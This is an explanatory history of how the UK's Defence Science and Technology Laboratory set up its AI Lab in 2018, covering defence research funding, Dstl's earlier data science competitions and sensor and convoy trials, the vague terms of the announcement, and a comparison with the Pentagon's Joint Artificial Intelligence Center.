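# The founding and launch of the Dstl AI Lab in 2018

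## How defence research was funded and steered before the Lab

From May 2018, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a British government research agency, grouped its work on artificial intelligence, machine learning and data science under the name AI Lab. Gavin Williamson, then Defence Secretary, announced the Lab as a single flagship for that work, intended to join up AI research across defence and get the results to the armed forces faster. Dstl is part of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), which is also by far its largest customer, so how much a new laboratory could change depended heavily on who already paid for research at Dstl and who chose the subjects.

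The Lab's remit covers artificial intelligence (AI), machine learning and data science, terms that overlap and that people use loosely. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Technology Framework* (2019), published sixteen months after the announcement, defines AI as a machine's ability to do work that ordinarily requires human intelligence. It defines machine learning as a computer system's ability to learn without a programmer spelling out each rule, and data science as drawing useful insights from data. The definition of AI allows any method, so a planning program with hand-written rules could qualify. Machine learning is a particular method, while data science is an activity that may involve no learning software, as when an analyst looks for patterns in spare-parts orders. Any total for "AI research" in defence therefore depends a lot on which of the three definitions the person counting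 used.

### An agency that lives on charges

The government created Dstl on 1 July 2001, when it split up the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. Much of Dstl's work is hard for the government to buy elsewhere. Its *Annual Report and Accounts 2017/18* (2018) records that, in the year before the AI Lab, Dstl scientists confirmed sarin in samples from Syria, examined the remains of the Parsons Green bomb and advised the emergency services after the nerve agent attack in Salisbury. On 31 March 2018 Dstl had 3,687 full-time-equivalent staff.

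Dstl is an executive agency, meaning a part of a ministry with its own chief executive and published accounts. Until 1 April 2017 it was also a trading fund, a government body that covers its costs from sales much as a company does. After that date it still recovered its running costs by charging customers, so a Dstl scientist with an idea usually still needed a customer to pay for the hours. MOD customers did stop paying towards depreciation, which cut their bills by about 5 per cent. Dstl also lost the right to reclaim VAT and came under the MOD's budget controls.

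### The path of the money

The largest of those customers was the MOD's Chief Scientific Adviser, who funds the ministry's core research programme. According to the MOD's *Science and Technology Strategy 2017*, this programme took 1.2 per cent of the defence budget. Michael Fallon, then Defence Secretary, put that budget at £36 billion in his September 2016 speech *Defence Innovation Initiative*. At that figure, the programme's share was about £430 million a year.

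The Research, Technology and Innovation Board, under the Minister for Defence Procurement, set the direction. It decided how much to spend on new military capabilities, on the knowledge the Ministry of Defence (MOD) needs to buy equipment sensibly, and on skills the country needs to keep. The Chief Scientific Adviser was responsible for the programme. His directorate, Defence Science and Technology, turned the board's direction into commissions. It had about 180 people in around 2023, according to the MOD's *Defence Science and Technology*. Dstl either did the commissioned work itself or contracted it out to companies and universities.

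Dstl reported the following income for the year to March 2018 and the year before.

| Customer | 2017/18 (£ million) | 2016/17 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Scientific Adviser (core research programme) | 312 | 351 |
| Rest of the MOD | 182 | 185 |
| Other government departments | 31 | 33 |
| Non-Exchequer customers, mainly joint work with allies | 12 | 11 |
| Estates and other income | 6 | 7 |
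| **Total** | **543** | **587** |

The core programme supplied 58 per cent of Dstl's income. Income from the programme fell by £39 million in a year, partly because of the new charging rules. If the 5 per cent cut in charges applied evenly across MOD customers, it accounts for roughly £18 million of the drop, leaving a real reduction of about 6 per cent. Dstl reported a like-for-like fall of 3 per cent in its total income. Still, sales were well below budget, and the shortfall was in the core programme.

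Dstl spent £225 million of the £543 million on outside contracts, materials and services, which it put at 42 per cent of all the work it delivered. It did not publish the split for the core programme alone, but at the same rate about £130 million of the Chief Scientific Adviser's £312 million would have gone to suppliers. About 35 per cent of Dstl's contracts went to small and medium-sized firms.

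This outside spending also fell when money was short. Dstl blamed late research contracts on uncertain funding early in the year and on tight controls that its customers imposed halfway through. It had wanted to place more of its programme with industry and universities but said that volatile funding made this difficult. Over the previous four years its annual spending had fallen by about 10 per cent from the peak of 2013/14, mainly because it subcontracted less. This was a particular problem for AI because it reduced defence's access to experts in companies, which by the MOD's own account were well ahead of government laboratories in many information technologies.

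The Chief Scientific Adviser was Dstl's main customer but not its owner. Another part of the MOD, Head Office and Commissioning Services, sponsored Dstl and assessed its performance twice a year. Gary Aitkenhead, who became Dstl's chief executive in January 2018 after two decades in the radio communications industry, said the governance arrangements had become more complex and that he would try to simplify them. The Chief Scientific Adviser had also introduced a new commissioning process, which Dstl's chair, David Pepper, wrote had needed a great deal of work on both sides. Pepper thought the next task was to make sure the process left room for "innovative and radical thinking".

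### Nine capability areas, none of them AI

Dstl sorted its expertise into nine capability areas: analysis; command, communications, intelligence and surveillance (C4ISR); chemical, biological and radiological defence; counter-terrorism and security; cyber; human capability; integrated survivability; platform systems; and weapons. Almost all of these are military purposes or threats. Machine learning is a technique that could serve most of them, so it had no area of its own. Software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs would most naturally belong with surveillance, a program that spots intruders on a network with cyber, and a self-driving supply truck with platform systems. Dstl was already doing this kind of work. It had helped run public data science competitions, and in October 2017 it joined American partners in Michigan for a demonstration that included a semi-autonomous supply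 convoy.

One argument for this arrangement is that a machine learning specialist who sits with sonar engineers learns what sonar data look like and what a submariner would tolerate in a tool. But it causes problems for anything that several areas need and no single customer has ordered, such as labelled training data, suitable computers, or a common way of testing whether a trained system is reliable. Under cost recovery, each project pays for its own needs, and two teams can unknowingly build the same thing. No published document records such duplication in Dstl's AI work before 2018, but we can infer from the structure that it was likely.

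Dstl's first assessment of what it called capability health, carried out in 2017/18, had the same gap. It scored the expertise of Dstl and its suppliers on twelve dimensions and published the results as red, amber or green by capability area, but AI had no entry. A shortage of machine learning staff across four areas could therefore have gone unnoticed if each area's overall rating was tolerable. The assessment also left little room for new capabilities. Dstl wrote that it could not bring every capability to green without more money from the MOD, and it had been supporting the fragile ones by taking more risk with the healthy ones. In February 2018 the MOD's internal auditors found a significant weakness in how Dstl managed risks in its research projects, which suggests that it had wider difficulty spotting problems that spanned projects.

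Funding was slightly better organised. In January 2017 the MOD's research board approved a new core research programme, to be fully introduced by 2019. "Data Science" was one of its more than fifty elements. The MOD apparently meant to spend between £5 million and £10 million a year on it, or about 2 to 3 per cent of what Dstl received from the core programme in 2017/18. Another element, "High Priority Autonomy", was one funding band higher. When the MOD announced the Lab, it spoke of £20 million of AI research. If that was a yearly sum, at least half of it must have come from outside the data science element, which is consistent with AI work being scattered among programmes with other names.

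### What the MOD wanted from research

Ministers had long complained that new ideas took too long to come into use. In a speech in September 2016, Fallon launched the Defence Innovation Initiative, a programme to bring outside ideas and firms into defence faster. He argued that private companies now led the development of technology, that adversaries could buy much of what they produced, and that the MOD had to change its habits as well as its equipment. He set out seven priorities, of which the closest to AI was better use of "big data" for timely decisions.

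*Advantage through Innovation*, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) prospectus for the initiative, set out plans for an Innovation Fund of around £800 million over ten years, a small group of outside advisers, and a unit to watch emerging technology. Up to 20 per cent of the science programme would go to high-risk research. A Defence and Security Accelerator, which Dstl came to host, would seek proposals from firms that had never worked for the MOD. The MOD opened the Accelerator with a £3 million competition for ways to analyse and exploit data. By October 2017 the Accelerator had assessed nearly 700 proposals, and over 40 per cent of submissions came from small firms new to defence.

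The money arrived slowly. In December 2018, Williamson told Parliament in his *Modernising Defence Programme update* that the Innovation Fund had put £20 million into projects that year and would grow to £50 million the next. Spending £800 million evenly over ten years would have meant £80 million a year.

The science strategy of October 2017 was the work of a new Chief Scientific Adviser, Hugh Durrant-Whyte, who had made his career in robotics. Its central aim was to "mainstream" science and technology, by which the Ministry of Defence meant that senior officials and officers should take scientific advice while still deciding on policy and purchases. The ministry thought they too often sought it only after deciding. The strategy described defence as "relatively good at generating new ideas" but less good at putting them into routine use, because a conservative culture held them back outside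 urgent operations. Ideas stalled when someone had to write a formal requirement, find a budget or run a procurement.

The remedies were modest. Every research project would have to answer a short set of plain questions, borrowed from the American research manager George Heilmeier, about what it was trying to do, who would care if it worked, and what it would cost. Projects also had to state what further development a result would need before anyone could use it. A successful project would probably have to find money for that development outside the core programme. The Ministry of Defence conceded that scientists could not remove the other obstacles by themselves and proposed to tackle them one by one. A laboratory inside Dstl could help improve the quality of research and contact with users, but it had no control over the requirements, budgets and procurement rules that, by this diagnosis,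 held up most ideas.

AI had a small place in the strategy. Machine learning appears four times, always as one example in a list with others such as synthetic biology, quantum technology and autonomy, and the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear. At the launch, ministers gave autonomy, cyber and sensor technology as examples of priorities, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Science and tech at core of defence as Minister launches new strategy*. The nearest thing to an AI priority is in a five-page companion to the strategy, the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Area of Research Interest*, where one of five priorities is "harnessing advances in information, big data and autonomy". Beneath it are questions for researchers about how the MOD could benefit from data science, how people could come to trust automated systems, and which decisions must stay with human operators for legal and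 ethical reasons. The document does not assign these questions to anyone.

In January 2018 Williamson opened a wider review, the Modernising Defence Programme, to strengthen the armed forces against what the government saw as growing threats from other states. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Modernising Defence Programme public consultation*, the final report came out on 18 December 2018 under three headings: mobilising existing forces, modernising through new technology and transforming the way the MOD does business. Williamson added a £160 million Transformation Fund for new military capabilities. The AI Lab was announced during the review, seven months before the final report, so although the announcement suited the theme of modernisation, the Lab cannot have been a product of the finished programme.

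### From 2017 to 2019

By September 2019 AI had become more prominent in Ministry of Defence planning. The MOD's *Defence Technology Framework* listed "Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science" as one of the seven technology families it thought most important, and expected it to radically change almost every area of defence activity. Since companies were investing heavily in the basic technology, the MOD thought defence money would probably go to military applications, to niche algorithms that the civil market was unlikely to develop, and to the problems of fitting AI into military systems at scale. The framework was meant to influence core research spending, so inclusion in it could bring funding. Dstl's language had changed too. Its corporate plan of August 2019, as summarised in ADS Group's *Dstl releases Corporate Plan 2019-24* (2019), included data science, machine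 learning and AI among the technologies already changing defence and security operations.

This is fair evidence that the MOD had begun to plan for AI as a separate field, but some of the contrast comes from the kind of document. The 2017 strategy is mostly about how science should reach decision-makers, while the framework is a catalogue of technologies. A catalogue from 2017 might well have had an entry for AI.

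The change is weak evidence of the Lab's influence. The Lab opened between the two documents, but that timing fits other explanations equally well. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) said it chose the families by expert judgement, considering industry, universities, policy and allies. Dstl scientists very likely took part, but the MOD did not name the experts. Its list of steps already taken towards its goals included the 2017 strategy, the Defence Innovation Initiative and the Transformation Fund, but not the Lab. *MOD unveils transformed approach to innovation* presented the framework to the public as a response to the Modernising Defence Programme. The data science element of the core programme had won approval sixteen months before the Lab was announced. The Lab and the new heading most likely both came from an interest in AI that was already growing inside the MOD. Crediting the Lab with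 the heading would require more direct evidence, such as a record of who drafted the AI entry or a research budget that changed on the Lab's advice.

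## Dstl's data science before 2018

In January 2017, the MOD's research board approved a data science programme. Dstl was then halfway through its most public data science experiment, a competition to label satellite images automatically. Since 2013 it had also been developing sensors that interpret their own data, and it was preparing trials of self-driving supply trucks with the US Army.

### The satellite-image competition

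Kaggle is a website where organisations post data and a problem, and anyone can compete to solve it. According to Dstl's *Crowdsourcing Innovative New Defence Technologies*, the site had more than 750,000 registered users in December 2016, when Dstl's competition opened. The top three prizes were $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000, from a fund of $100,000. Dstl wanted software to help its image analysts, who still found roads, buildings and vehicles largely by eye.

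Each image covered one square kilometre. Competitors had to write software that marked the pixels belonging to each of ten classes of object, from crops to cars. A pixel could belong to several classes, such as when a car was on a road. Dstl supplied 25 labelled images for training and tested the software on others. The images came from WorldView-3, a commercial satellite. Each pixel from its sharpest sensor covers 31 centimetres of ground, so a car is about 14 pixels long and 6 wide.

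The scoring rule was the Jaccard index, which compares the set of pixels the software marked ($A$) with the set that truly belonged to the class ($B$):

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a program marks 100 pixels as road, the real road has 80, and 60 are in both sets. The two sets together cover 120 pixels, so the score is 60/120, or 0.5. Kaggle scored each of the ten classes this way and averaged the results, so rare classes counted as much as common ones. Nowaczyński, Romaniuk, Jakubowski and colleagues reported in *Deep learning for satellite imagery via image segmentation* that crops covered 28 per cent of the area and vehicles 0.02 per cent, yet the two vehicle classes made up a fifth of the total score. Their team came fourth of 419 with an average of 0.46, and the winner scored 0.49.

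The third-placed team published the fullest account of its method, *Satellite Imagery Feature Detection using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Iglovikov, Mushinskiy and Osin, 2017). The team adapted U-Net, a neural network that other researchers had designed for medical images. U-Net first shrinks an image in stages, which lets it use the area around each point, then enlarges it again. At each enlargement it brings back fine detail from the matching earlier stage, so it can place boundaries precisely. For every pixel, it outputs the probability that the pixel belongs to the class.

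The team trained a separate network for each of six classes: buildings, other structures, roads, tracks, trees and crops. Each network was trained on squares of 112 by 112 pixels, cut at random from the 25 images and flipped or rotated to add variety. The input included infrared bands.

A network learns by gradually reducing an error measure. The Jaccard index cannot serve as one directly, because it jumps whenever a pixel switches from unmarked to marked. Iglovikov and colleagues therefore put probabilities in place of the yes-or-no marks, which gave a smooth version, $J_m$, and had the network minimise

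$$L = H - \log J_m$$

where $H$ is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is heaviest for confident wrong answers about individual pixels.

Predictions were worse near the edge of each square, where the network had less context, so the team kept only the central 80 by 80 pixels. Blank padding around the full images made the network wrongly detect a building around the whole perimeter, probably because the sudden change in brightness looked like a wall. The team fixed this by filling the padding with a mirror image of the scene.

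For water the team dropped neural networks altogether, because the training images contained too little of it. Water reflects more green light than near-infrared, so a simple ratio of the two picks it out:

$$NDWI = \frac{GREEN - NIR}{GREEN + NIR}$$

The team combined this with a similar index, marked every pixel above a threshold as water, and separated rivers from ponds by area. This method also mislabelled some metal roofs as water. The table gives the team's scores on the public test images, which competitors could use to check their progress, and on the private ones, which decided the final ranking.

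| Class | Public images | Private images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterways | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Crops | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Trees | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Buildings | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Roads | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Standing water | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Tracks | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Other structures | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Large vehicles | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Small vehicles | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The best result, for waterways, came from a formula that used no deep learning. The worst results were for vehicles, which are presumably among the things a military analyst most wants to find. Their scores of 0.03 and zero are too low to be explained by slight misalignment, even though the Jaccard index is harsh on small objects. An outline of a car that is the right size but one pixel off in each direction still scores about 0.63. More labelled images might have helped more than a better network. Nowaczyński and colleagues, who also struggled with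 vehicles, blamed the small number in the training set, which made their results vary widely from one test to the next.

### The claim of a sevenfold return

About a week after the competition closed, Dstl (2017) called it a great success. It had attracted over 5,000 solutions, which Dstl equated to more than £2.5 million of research and a sevenfold return on the cost of running it. Dstl did not explain these figures, but they imply a value of £500 per solution and a cost of about £360,000. The prizes were worth roughly £80,000 at the time. The contract notice from Dstl (2017) valued the contract at between £10,000 and £113,000, so at least two-thirds of the £360,000 must have been spent outside it, perhaps on staff time and image labelling.

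£500 might pay for a day or so of skilled work, and some solutions took far longer. The count of 5,000 solutions is a bigger problem, since it works out to about twelve from each of the 419 teams. Competitors could submit a result, see the score at once, change something and try again, so many of the solutions were probably small variations on one another. Different teams' work also overlapped. Nowaczyński and colleagues wrote that U-Net was the default choice for them and for other competitors.

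Even a perfect count of submissions would measure how hard the competitors worked. Dstl gained only from methods it could use and from what it learned about the problem. For instance, the narrow gap between first and fourth place was useful evidence of how much anyone could get out of 25 training images with the methods of the time.

The competition's value is better judged by what Dstl would have spent to get the same results itself. A Dstl spokesperson told Airforce Technology that this "could have taken us several years". Based on Dstl's 2017/18 income minus its outside spending, £360,000 would have paid for about four of its staff for a year. If a team of four would have needed more than a year, the competition was decent value, but this falls well short of showing a sevenfold return.

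It is unclear whether anyone used the results. Dstl wrote that the algorithms and software "will be used in a number of projects", but it named none, and its spokesperson could not tell Airforce Technology anything further. Secrecy could easily explain this, since the intended users were intelligence analysts. But Dstl made the promise a week after the closing date, while it was still analysing the entries, so it is weak evidence of use. The third-placed method may have been the most practical. Iglovikov and colleagues argued that it would be easier to put into production than the top two, which relied on complicated combinations of models.

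### The Data Science Challenge

Dstl launched a second competition on 3 April 2017, this time on its own website. Dstl's *Making sense of big data to improve the nation's defence* set out two tasks, each with a prize fund of £40,000. In "Safe passage", entrants had to detect vehicles in aerial images and sort them into types such as buses, cars and motorbikes. In "Growing instability", they had to predict topic tags for news reports, so that analysts could follow a developing crisis or a theme such as terrorism. Entries closed on 17 May.

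Dstl, the Government Office for Science, and the intelligence agencies MI5 and the Secret Intelligence Service sponsored the challenge, which suggests that demand for such tools went well beyond the armed forces. The challenge was part of the Defence Innovation Initiative, as was the Kaggle competition.

Dstl had probably chosen the "Safe passage" task before the Kaggle competition closed, since "Safe passage" opened less than four weeks afterwards, so the task was probably not a response to the poor vehicle scores on Kaggle, though it looks like one. Dstl promised to announce the winners at the end of May, but there appears to be no published list of winners or scores, so we can't tell whether entrants did any better with vehicles the second time.

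### Sensors that interpret their own data

SAPIENT (Sensing for Asset Protection with Integrated Electronic Networked Technology) was a slower and more expensive project. It began in 2013, according to *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023). Dstl and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, jointly funded it.

SAPIENT was designed to help guards who watch banks of screens. People's attention begins to slip after 20 to 30 minutes of watching, according to research cited by Thomas, Marshall and colleagues in *Towards Sensor Modular Autonomy for Persistent Land Intelligence Surveillance and Reconnaissance (ISR)*. Adding cameras makes this worse. In SAPIENT, each sensor has its own processor and does the first stage of the watching. For example, a thermal camera normally sends a short message instead of video, reporting that it has detected a person,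 where the person is, that the person is crawling, and a confidence level. A central decision-making module combines the messages from all the sensors, identifies the important ones, alerts the guard and directs the sensors where to look next.

Because SAPIENT divided the work between the sensors and a central module, some sensors could report detections at 20 per cent confidence, and the central module could discard those that the other sensors did not support. Designers of ordinary systems usually set the threshold at 50 per cent to limit false alarms. However, SAPIENT's central module works from summaries and cannot normally go back to the raw data, which might contain something the sensor missed.

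QinetiQ, a defence company, built the camera module and integrated the system. Durham University supplied the thermal imager, and three smaller firms supplied the radar, the laser scanner and the decision-making module. In September 2015 they demonstrated the system against people acting as intruders around a fenced compound. In the hardest scenario, attackers approached from both sides and disabled three sensors, leaving one side of the fence unwatched. The central module turned a camera and a radar to cover the gap, and occasionally turned them back to the entrance for a brief check.

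Thomas and colleagues concluded that the system "performed very well", but they collected no performance figures. They described the event as a demonstration to show that the concept was feasible and provoke discussion about uses. They also placed more overlapping sensors around the compound than a real site would probably have. So the demonstration is good evidence that the parts could work together, but little evidence of how many intruders the system would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm.

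In December 2015, Dstl's *Plug and play autonomous sensors* reported that the partners were looking for ways to exploit the SAPIENT technology. It succeeded much later in a different field, counter-drone systems. According to the Ministry of Defence's *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, SAPIENT is now the MOD's standard for these systems, and NATO is adopting it as the basis of its own. Users mainly adopted the common format for messages between sensors and the central module. Dstl published this format, and any firm can use it for free. A firm can switch to better detection software without changing the rest of the system. By contrast, the algorithms from the Kaggle competition had no obvious system to plug into.

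### Self-driving resupply

The trials with the US Army focused on the "last mile", the final and often most dangerous stretch of a supply route to troops at the front. British and American ministers announced the programme at the Farnborough air show in 2016 (Ministry of Defence, *UK and US look to robotics help for 'last mile'*). Dstl led the UK side with the British Army.

The first demonstration, in Michigan in late 2017, was less autonomous than some of its publicity suggested. The Ministry of Defence's *Xbox controllers, Hoverbikes and robotic trucks trialled by British and American Armies* described a driverless British truck leading two American ones in an unmanned convoy. Dstl's *US and UK Armies lead the way in world-first for robotic vehicles* added that safety drivers monitored the vehicles, which followed satellite-navigation waypoints or live information at up to 25 miles an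 hour. Soldiers steered a smaller 4x4 remotely with a games controller. A drone that could lift more than 100 kilograms also took part. The MOD had also picked 25 winners, many of them start-ups, in a competition for further resupply ideas.

The trials ended in Michigan in September 2019 with a larger convoy and three weeks of delivery runs by small ground vehicles and drones. By then, according to Dstl's *Coalition Autonomous Systems*, both countries' trucks carried autonomy equipment from the American research centre, so the British gained more from the convoy in experience than in technology of their own. After three years of trials, the Army had yet to adopt the technology, though its head of logistics capability said that bringing the results into its modernisation programmes was "now a priority". Dstl's accounts of the two events give speeds and payloads, but not how often a safety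 driver had to take over, which would better show how close the trucks were to routine use.

Both SAPIENT and the resupply trials later became showcases for the AI Lab. In *Challenges around socio-technical AI Systems in Defence*, the lab's head, Meers (2020), put the industry contracts for resupply at about £8 million.

### Too few data scientists

A Dstl spokesperson told Airforce Technology that one reason for turning to crowdsourcing was that Dstl had a limited number of data scientists, whose skills were in "huge demand". Competitions brought in outside help for a few months, but the competitors then went back to their own jobs, and Dstl still needed people who could judge the entries and turn them into working tools.

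Dstl's partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science, was longer-lasting. In August 2015, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ agreed in principle to work with the Institute (GCHQ, 2015). Dstl's involvement dates from 28 June 2017, when the Institute announced a defence and security partnership with GCHQ and the MOD. Research Professional News' *Turing Institute announces defence and security partnership* (2017) named Dstl and Joint Forces Command, then the MOD body responsible for capabilities shared by the three services, as participants. The partnership is nearly a year older than the AI Lab, although Dstl's *Annual Report and Accounts 2018/19* (2019) presented it among the achievements of the Lab's first year.

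Its early work included a week-long event at which about seventy researchers worked on problems from several organisations. Dstl's *Using the power of data science to answer world-wide challenges* (2018) explains that Dstl asked whether machine learning could find weaknesses in software that a hacker might exploit. By 2019 Dstl was sending some of its data scientists to work at the Institute, and Institute staff were training others at Dstl. This could ease the shortage in a way that prize money could not, though Dstl did not publish how many people took part.

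Labelled data was the other obvious shortage, and more staff would have only partly solved it. Three of the projects needed software that could recognise vehicles, and each classified them differently. On Kaggle, motorbikes counted as small vehicles, along with cars and vans. The Data Science Challenge treated motorbikes and cars as separate types. SAPIENT's radar distinguished two-wheeled vehicles from four-wheeled ones, and heavy vehicles from medium and light ones. Radar data would have needed its own labels, but the satellite and aerial images were similar enough that a shared scheme might have let one project reuse some of the other's labels. None of the published accounts mentions anyone at Dstl responsible for arranging this.

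## The announcement of May 2018 and what it promised

A central AI body at Dstl could have arranged shared labels and other things that no single project would pay for. It is hard to tell from the announcement whether the AI Lab was meant to be that body. Williamson announced the Lab on 21 May 2018, at the first joint meeting of the British and American defence innovation boards. The Ministry of Defence published the news the next day in a press release, *Flagship AI Lab announced as Defence Secretary hosts first meet*, which is mostly about the meeting and describes the Lab in only two paragraphs. No charter or founding order appears to be public, so those paragraphs are the best evidence of what the ministry intended.

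### The two boards

The US Defense Innovation Board advises the leaders of the Defense Department. Its members come from companies, universities and non-profit organisations, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. The MOD named three of them: Eric Schmidt, former chair of Google; Michael McQuade of the engineering company United Technologies; and Sally Donnelly, a former adviser to the US Defense Secretary. The trade news site Defence Online reported that all three were in the visiting group. On the British side, the MOD named only Williamson and a junior defence minister, Guto Bebb. Williamson promised a return visit later in the year, at which the two boards would draw up joint recommendations.

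The British board was the group of outside advisers that the Defence Innovation Initiative had called for in 2016. According to the Ministry of Defence's *World Class Innovators at the MOD*, it first met in July 2017, and its members included the astronaut Tim Peake and the former McLaren chairman Ron Dennis.

The first annual report of the Defence Innovation External Advisory Panel (2018), finished a month before the joint meeting, contained ten recommendations. They included faster contracts, a separate cyber force and a chief innovation officer, but not an AI laboratory. The panel mentioned AI mainly as something the MOD had to understand well enough to buy. It also thought that defence would gain its main advantage from adapting other industries' technology rather than developing its own. These are reasons to doubt that the report prompted the Lab. The Lab was still compatible with the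 panel's approach, since adapting civilian AI takes people who understand it, and the panel wanted the MOD to pay more for data scientists.

The panel shared both aims that people later attached to the Lab. It complained of duplication between "islands of innovation" in the armed forces and of a "valley of death" between research and purchase. It proposed stricter remedies than anything in the Lab's announcement, such as having the MOD fund an innovation project only when a user was willing to buy the result if it worked.

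The Ministry of Defence (MOD) replied to the panel on 30 November 2018. Its *Innovation in Defence* (2018) gave an AI hackathon and Programme Nelson as examples of AI work. The Royal Navy had set up Programme Nelson, which had its own data platform, in 2017 to bring AI into naval warfare. The reply did not mention the AI Lab. The omission is odd, since the lab was a six-month-old flagship, but the MOD's innovation unit produced the reply and may have chosen programmes it knew well.

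### What "single flagship" could mean

The MOD called the Lab "a single flagship for Artificial Intelligence, machine learning and data science in defence". This is the only phrase in the release that clearly points towards coordination, and it can be read in at least two ways. The Lab might have been the lead body for all AI work in defence, including the Navy's, or it might have brought three overlapping subjects under one name at Dstl. The words "in defence" favour the first reading, but WiredGov's shorter version, *Defence Secretary Announces Flagship Artificial Intelligence Lab*, omits them and describes a flagship "at the Dstl". Neither version gives the Lab authority over anyone else's projects or a duty to keep a list of them.

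Such a list would have been useful. In a freedom-of-information reply, the Ministry of Defence (2023) said a 2019 data collection exercise had found about 140 AI activities across the front-line commands, Dstl, the MOD's equipment-buying organisation and others. If the MOD needed a special exercise to count them a year after the launch, it probably had no complete register when Williamson spoke.

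The evidence for faster adoption is weaker. According to the release, the Lab would "enhance and accelerate" the country's capability in applying AI to defence and security problems. "Application" suggests practical use, but a laboratory can get better at applied research without any unit receiving a tool sooner, and the MOD also promised "high-level research". It did not mention trials with users, routes to purchase or money for turning a prototype into a product. It brought up procurement and user needs only when summarising the panel's report.

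The announcement can fairly be read as promising coordination, at least within Dstl. Faster adoption is mostly an inference from one verb and from ministers' statements elsewhere about innovation. Defence Online went further, reporting that the Lab would "centralise development" of AI in the defence sector, which the MOD had not promised.

### The research areas

The MOD named six subjects for the Lab: autonomous vehicles, intelligent systems, countering fake news, using information to prevent or calm conflicts, strengthening computer network defences, and improving decision aids for commanders. A decision aid might compare possible supply routes and leave the choice to an officer.

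Several of these continued existing work. Dstl already had the resupply trucks, and UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, reported that it had recently worked with the Alan Turing Institute on finding weaknesses in software. The influence of information on conflict was further from Dstl's best-known AI projects, and the MOD did not explain what it had in mind. This item is also the hardest to judge, because software can be scored on how many false stories it catches, but there is no similar test for whether a message deterred an attack.

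The list omits satellite and aerial images, even though Dstl had run two public competitions on them in the previous eighteen months. The term "intelligent systems" is broad enough to cover image analysis and almost anything else. The list has no priorities, projects or dates, so it reads more like a set of examples for the press than a research programme.

### Two sums of money, neither for the Lab

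Readers could mistake two figures in the release for the Lab's budget. The smaller, "more than £20 million", is the value of the AI-related research that Dstl "currently delivers", so it describes existing work. If this is a yearly sum, it equals just under 4 per cent of Dstl's whole income and about 6 per cent of the £312 million that the core research programme paid Dstl in 2017/18. The 6 per cent may be too high, because other customers could have paid for some of the AI work.

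For comparison, Burt (2018), in *Off the Leash*, a report for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, put Dstl's spending in 2015/16 at about £14.4 million on unmanned aircraft and £25.2 million on sensors. AI was therefore already a mid-sized subject at Dstl. The £20 million figure is imprecise, however, because some of the aircraft money went on software for planning missions and coordinating swarms of drones, which some people might count as "related to AI" and others might not.

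The MOD added that the £20 million was "forecast to grow significantly", but gave no figure, date or source of funds. It could have increased the total by relabelling existing projects. *MOD launches AI Lab as it hosts first ever US-UK defence innovation* (2018), on the recruitment site CyberSecurityJobsite, reworded the forecast as growth in "investment", which sounds more like a commitment of new money.

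The larger figure came from Bebb, who said that the UK "has invested £800 million on boosting innovation over the next decade". Most of this was planned spending, not money already spent, and it came from the 2016 Innovation Fund. ADS's *Defence Secretary unveils MoD innovation panel* reported that Fallon was already promoting the fund when he introduced the first panel members in early 2017. The fund was for innovation of every kind, and Bebb did not link any of it to the Lab.

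### A building or a name

Some of the press took the Lab for a new building. Army Technology called it a "new facility" that Dstl had "built to carry out" research, and CyberSecurityJobsite also described it as a new facility. This reading is understandable, because the MOD used the words "lab", "hub" and "new creation" and placed the Lab at Porton Down, the best known of Dstl's six sites. But the MOD did not mention construction, equipment or staff moving there.

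Dstl's *AI and data science* later described the Lab quite differently, as something that "links up all AI-related work across Dstl's varied programmes" and supports an internal community of specialists who share what they know. Plans change, so this description can't settle what the MOD planned in 2018, but it fits the original release better than the press accounts do. A group of existing projects needs no building cost or opening ceremony, and the only AI spending in the release was money that Dstl was already receiving. The description also covers only Dstl's work, a narrower scope than a flagship for the whole of defence.

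This may explain some of what the MOD left out. It did not name a head for the Lab or give its budget, staff numbers, targets or opening date. The Lab had a head by April 2019, when Dstl quoted Steven Meers as Head of AI Lab in publicity for a conference. No parliamentary answer or freedom-of-information release giving the Lab's budget or staff numbers appears to be public.

The nearest answer on spending came in September 2025, when an MP asked how much the MOD as a whole had spent on developing and buying AI-enabled systems. The defence minister Luke Pollard replied, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that the MOD did not hold specific figures because AI was embedded in other projects. The same reasoning could apply to the Lab. If its work consisted of projects that various customers paid for, Dstl might never have drawn up a single budget for it. Even so, someone must have approved salaries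 for the people who ran the Lab and organised its community.

Without targets, nobody outside the MOD could later judge whether the Lab had met its own aims. A simple measure would have been enough, such as the number of projects sharing data or the time from a successful trial to a purchase decision.

### The Pentagon's centre

Five weeks after Williamson's announcement, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan ordered the creation of a central AI body for his department, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in a memorandum of 27 June 2018. The law firm Covington (2018) quoted its aims, which included "accelerating the delivery of AI-enabled capabilities" and synchronising the department's AI activities. The British release only implies these two aims.

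Breaking Defense (2018) reported that the memorandum also gave the centre oversight of almost all AI projects in the armed services and defence agencies, except those under $15 million, and that the centre would set common standards and provide shared data and tools. Military Times (2018) added that the Pentagon wanted the first large projects to start within 90 days, and that the centre would take over Project Maven, a controversial existing AI programme. Futurism put the estimated cost at $1.7 billion over six years.

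| | AI Lab, as announced | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center |
|---|---|---|
| Public basis | Press release, 22 May 2018 | Memorandum, 27 June 2018 |
| Reports to | Not stated | The department's Chief Information Officer, Dana Deasy |
| Power over other bodies' projects | None stated | Oversight of most projects of $15 million or more |
| First deadline | None | First large projects within 90 days |
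| Money | None stated for the Lab | About $1.7 billion over six years |

Spread evenly, the American estimate is about $280 million a year, roughly ten times Dstl's £20 million, but the American defence budget was also more than ten times the British one. The figures also measure different things, since the American one is the estimated cost of a new centre and Dstl's is the value of research already under way.

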